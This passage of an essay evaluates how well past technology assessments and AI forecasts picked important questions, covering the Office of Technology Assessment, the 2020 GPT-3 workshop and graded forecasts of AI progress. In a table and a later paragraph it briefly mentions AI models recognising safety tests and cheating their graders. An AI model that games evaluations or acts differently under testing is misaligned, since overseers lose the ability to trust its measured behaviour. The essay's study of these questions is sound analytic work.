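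Stirling points out that in this case, as with mad cow disease, dissenters raised the alarm before anyone had formally described the danger as a risk. An official assessment could have covered every recognised risk competently and still have missed the one that mattered. An evaluator should therefore compare an assessor's list with what outsiders were saying at the time. But a collection of late lessons includes only warnings that proved right, so it can't show how often dissenters are wrong.

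With the agreement, governments heeded the warning about ozone. The worst forecasts didn't come true, but few people call them a false alarm, because scientists had measured the damage before governments acted.

### An office that nobody graded for accuracy

There seems to be no published study of how often assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment proved right, though its publications, about 750 in all, ought to provide a much larger sample.

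*Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by the Office of Technology Assessment, is probably the closest thing to a test of whether early assessments picked the questions that mattered, but it didn't compare the reports' contents with later events. Five staff members examined 18 reports, two from each of the Office's nine programmes. Programme managers chose the reports, so the sample may have favoured the better ones. The reviewers rated 10 of the 18 very good or excellent for readability and found that 8 had no index. They also asked four former congressional staff what makes a good report. All four wanted reports that were easy to read, objective and on time, while accuracy appeared only among the further criteria.

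Outside evaluations of the Office are just as general. A 1977 review by the Government Accountability Office credited the Office with "significant contributions", according to Bunk, an American history website. The Congressional Research Service records that critics told Congress the Office was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications. This criticism concerns which questions the Office picked, but it doesn't include a count of how often the Office missed such implications.

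The Office's assessments are also hard to grade. The CT scanner report made no recommendations, so it contains little to mark as right or wrong. In the 1980s the Office warned that President Reagan's planned missile defence offered little assurance of protecting the country. The United States never built the full system, so nobody can test that judgement directly.

### The GPT-3 workshop of 2020

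On October 14, 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had introduced that year. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion and lists ten research questions drawn from it. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Question in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
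|---|---|
| Why do models improve so much with scale, and can they scale more efficiently? | Training has become far more efficient, but nobody fully understands why scale works so well |
| What are the limits of scaling, and will other techniques be necessary? | Scale achieved a great deal, but reasoning also improved through reinforcement learning |
| How can people find the limits of a model's abilities, and can it abstain when unsure? | Open, since testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability |
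| How can models learn efficiently from images and other data besides text? | Largely solved in ordinary products |
| How do different ways of steering models towards human values compare? | Several methods work, but nobody can predict how far they carry over to new situations |
| Who should have access, and which tests show that a model is safe for a given use? | Disputed, and models now recognise many tests |
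| How can universities help to develop guardrails, and get the computing power for it? | Mostly open, with much of the evidence still inside companies |
| How can different disciplines work together on bias? | Partly open, since models still serve some cultures much better than others |
| Is commercial spam or state disinformation the bigger threat? | Too narrow, since cyberattacks and biological weapons have become major concerns |
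| How cheap and easy is misuse compared with other methods? | Partly answered, for example by the biology trial with 153 novices |

Most of these questions still matter. The question about images was the weakest choice for a public research programme, because companies had strong reasons to answer it themselves. OpenAI released DALL-E, a model trained on both text and images, shortly after the workshop.

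The success is less impressive than it looks because the questions are broad. The limits of scaling, like the British government's critical uncertainties, would have stayed important in almost any future.

The participants' more specific ideas are a harder test, with mixed results. Some thought other developers would need only six to nine months to reproduce a leader's results. A comment on *How did Leopold do?*, a forum post about another set of forecasts, put the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the frontier in 2026. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the participants were right that a leader has little time to set norms for everyone else.

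Disinformation took up much of the discussion. One participant doubted the danger was so large, because photography and Photoshop had caused similar fears and human writers might still be cheaper. Others expected automation to cost much less. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". This supports the doubter so far, although successful propaganda may be hard to detect.

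The biggest omissions concern what models would do on their own. The ten questions don't mention systems that work on a computer for days, cheat their graders or speed up AI research. They also leave out jobs, although the participants had discussed them at some length. The summary lists reinforcement learning from human feedback only as one of nine possible remedies for bias. Developers later used it to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions.

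It is hard to tell whether the workshop changed anything. Unlike the nanotechnology panel, it included people from the company that made the product, who could act without waiting for a government. But OpenAI was already controlling access to GPT-3 before the workshop, and it might have taken the later steps anyway.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts are easier to grade than lists of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which covered four AI benchmarks. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent.

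The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters who were accurate in the short term held no consistent view on the long-term risks.

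The institute's expert panel had a similar surprise in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

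A 10 percent forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, since one in ten events given that forecast should happen. The sceptics' reasons are more revealing. Some cited the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, a reason unrelated to what AI could do. Others argued that these problems needed deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce, and that success at the Olympiad was no guide to whether AI could solve them. This second group misjudged what this kind of AI could do, as well as how soon it could do it.

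People who followed AI closely did better at forecasting a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Subject of the forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
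|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

About half of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but by the end of 2024 it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the figure given, but revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

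The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They were predicting a company's decision, and the biology trial found no clear benefit to novices, so they may have underestimated OpenAI's caution more than the threat. Epoch AI's post, however, treats the forecast as underestimating the danger.

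Long-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated when AI would match people, based on how much computing power it might need and how fast computing power was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her premises held up very well but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. That verdict is provisional because AI hasn't matched people yet. Cotra also took part in the 2025 survey and came third out of 421.

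*AI 2027* erred the other way. The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. In April 2026 a separate scorecard, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, though 9 of the others were not yet testable.

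Most of these groups misjudged the speed of progress, usually by underestimating it. Errors about which abilities AI would develop are harder to count but may matter more to an assessor, because a forecast can cover only the abilities that someone thought to ask about. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) notes that researchers have often been wrong about which tasks would be easy for machines. The workshop made this sort of error by not mentioning AI agents.

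Forecasts of AI's effects have been the least reliable, with errors in both directions. The 2025 survey's revenue forecast was far too low. One of the forecasts graded in *How did Leopold do?* was for annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest figure by that spring was $60 billion. Forecasters can extrapolate from regular benchmark scores, but good data on how AI changes work, crime or public opinion are scarcer. Epoch AI's post recommends collecting more.

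### How much a handful of cases can show

The nanotechnology report and the GPT-3 workshop both picked several questions that proved important. Even if both count as clear successes, a method that succeeds only 22 percent of the time would produce two successes in a row about one time in 20. Two cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often early assessment works.

The records are also uneven. Members of the nanotechnology panel helped to review its legacy, and the review covers only the years up to 2009. *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report both graded their own forecasts. The State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 yearly forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as full hits. Both published their misses, but they also decided what counted as a miss.

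The mouse experiments show that assessors can find a useful question by analogy before anyone is known to have been hurt, and that researchers may study it even without government funding. The cases of silver particles and AI agents show that a well-informed panel can miss a major development only a few years away.

To learn how often assessors choose the right questions, evaluators need lists of questions that nobody can change afterwards. Assessors could record who needs each answer and by when, along with the questions they rejected. Independent graders could then check whether the rejected questions would have been better choices. The 2022 tournament partly does this, because its organisers fixed the questions and dates in advance. Its next group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability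 of 1 percent, and specialists gave it 9 percent.
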